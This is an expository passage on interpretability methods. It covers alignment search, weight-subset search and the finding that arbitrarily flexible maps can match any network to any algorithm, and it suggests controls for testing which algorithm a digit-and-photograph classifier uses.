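Single units rarely correspond to single variables, so researchers usually search for a combination of units to swap. *Distributed alignment search*, for example, looks for directions in a layer's activity that behave like the algorithm's variable. *Break It Down* (2023) searches the weights instead. It starts with a network trained on a rule with two parts, such as whether one shape is inside another and whether the two are in contact, and looks for a subset of the weights that computes one part and ignores the other. A similar search in Du's network would look for weights that identify the digit whatever the photograph shows. Finding them would be evidence of separate components but would not show the order in which the network uses them.

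A search can also find a match too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A layer's activity usually differs for every input, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from it. The map can then compute what the algorithm would do and supply activity that leads the network to the right answer. Because the map does this computation, the match reveals nothing about the network.

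Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. On the hierarchical equality task, nonlinear maps reached more than 80% agreement for networks with random weights. Earlier work had found that the first layer was easier to match to the algorithm than the others, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps. Agreement reached 100% for language models with random weights on the task of identifying which of two people is the recipient. With a map this flexible, a researcher could match Du's network to a digit-first tree, a photograph-first tree or a list of eight answers.

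The theorem does not apply if the map has to be linear. Sutter and colleagues accept that requiring a linear map makes the test meaningful, but object that this assumes networks store information linearly, which some evidence contradicts. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. In their experiments, however, language models needed simpler maps for perfect agreement as training progressed. The map's complexity is therefore informative, and researchers should report it along with the agreement score.

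A reasonable precaution for Du's networks would be to run the same search on a network with random weights and on one trained on freely paired images. The search should also cover several algorithms, including the additive rule and the two distinctions. If a linear map fitted the digit-first algorithm much better than the others, and only in the coupled network, that would be evidence that the coupled network uses that algorithm.

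Du's papers report no readouts from earlier layers and no swaps of internal activity. The layer-by-layer studies of Tsoy and Konstantinov and of the medical images do not supply the missing evidence either, because they tied each value of the spurious feature to a single label, so no choice between labels remained for a second stage.
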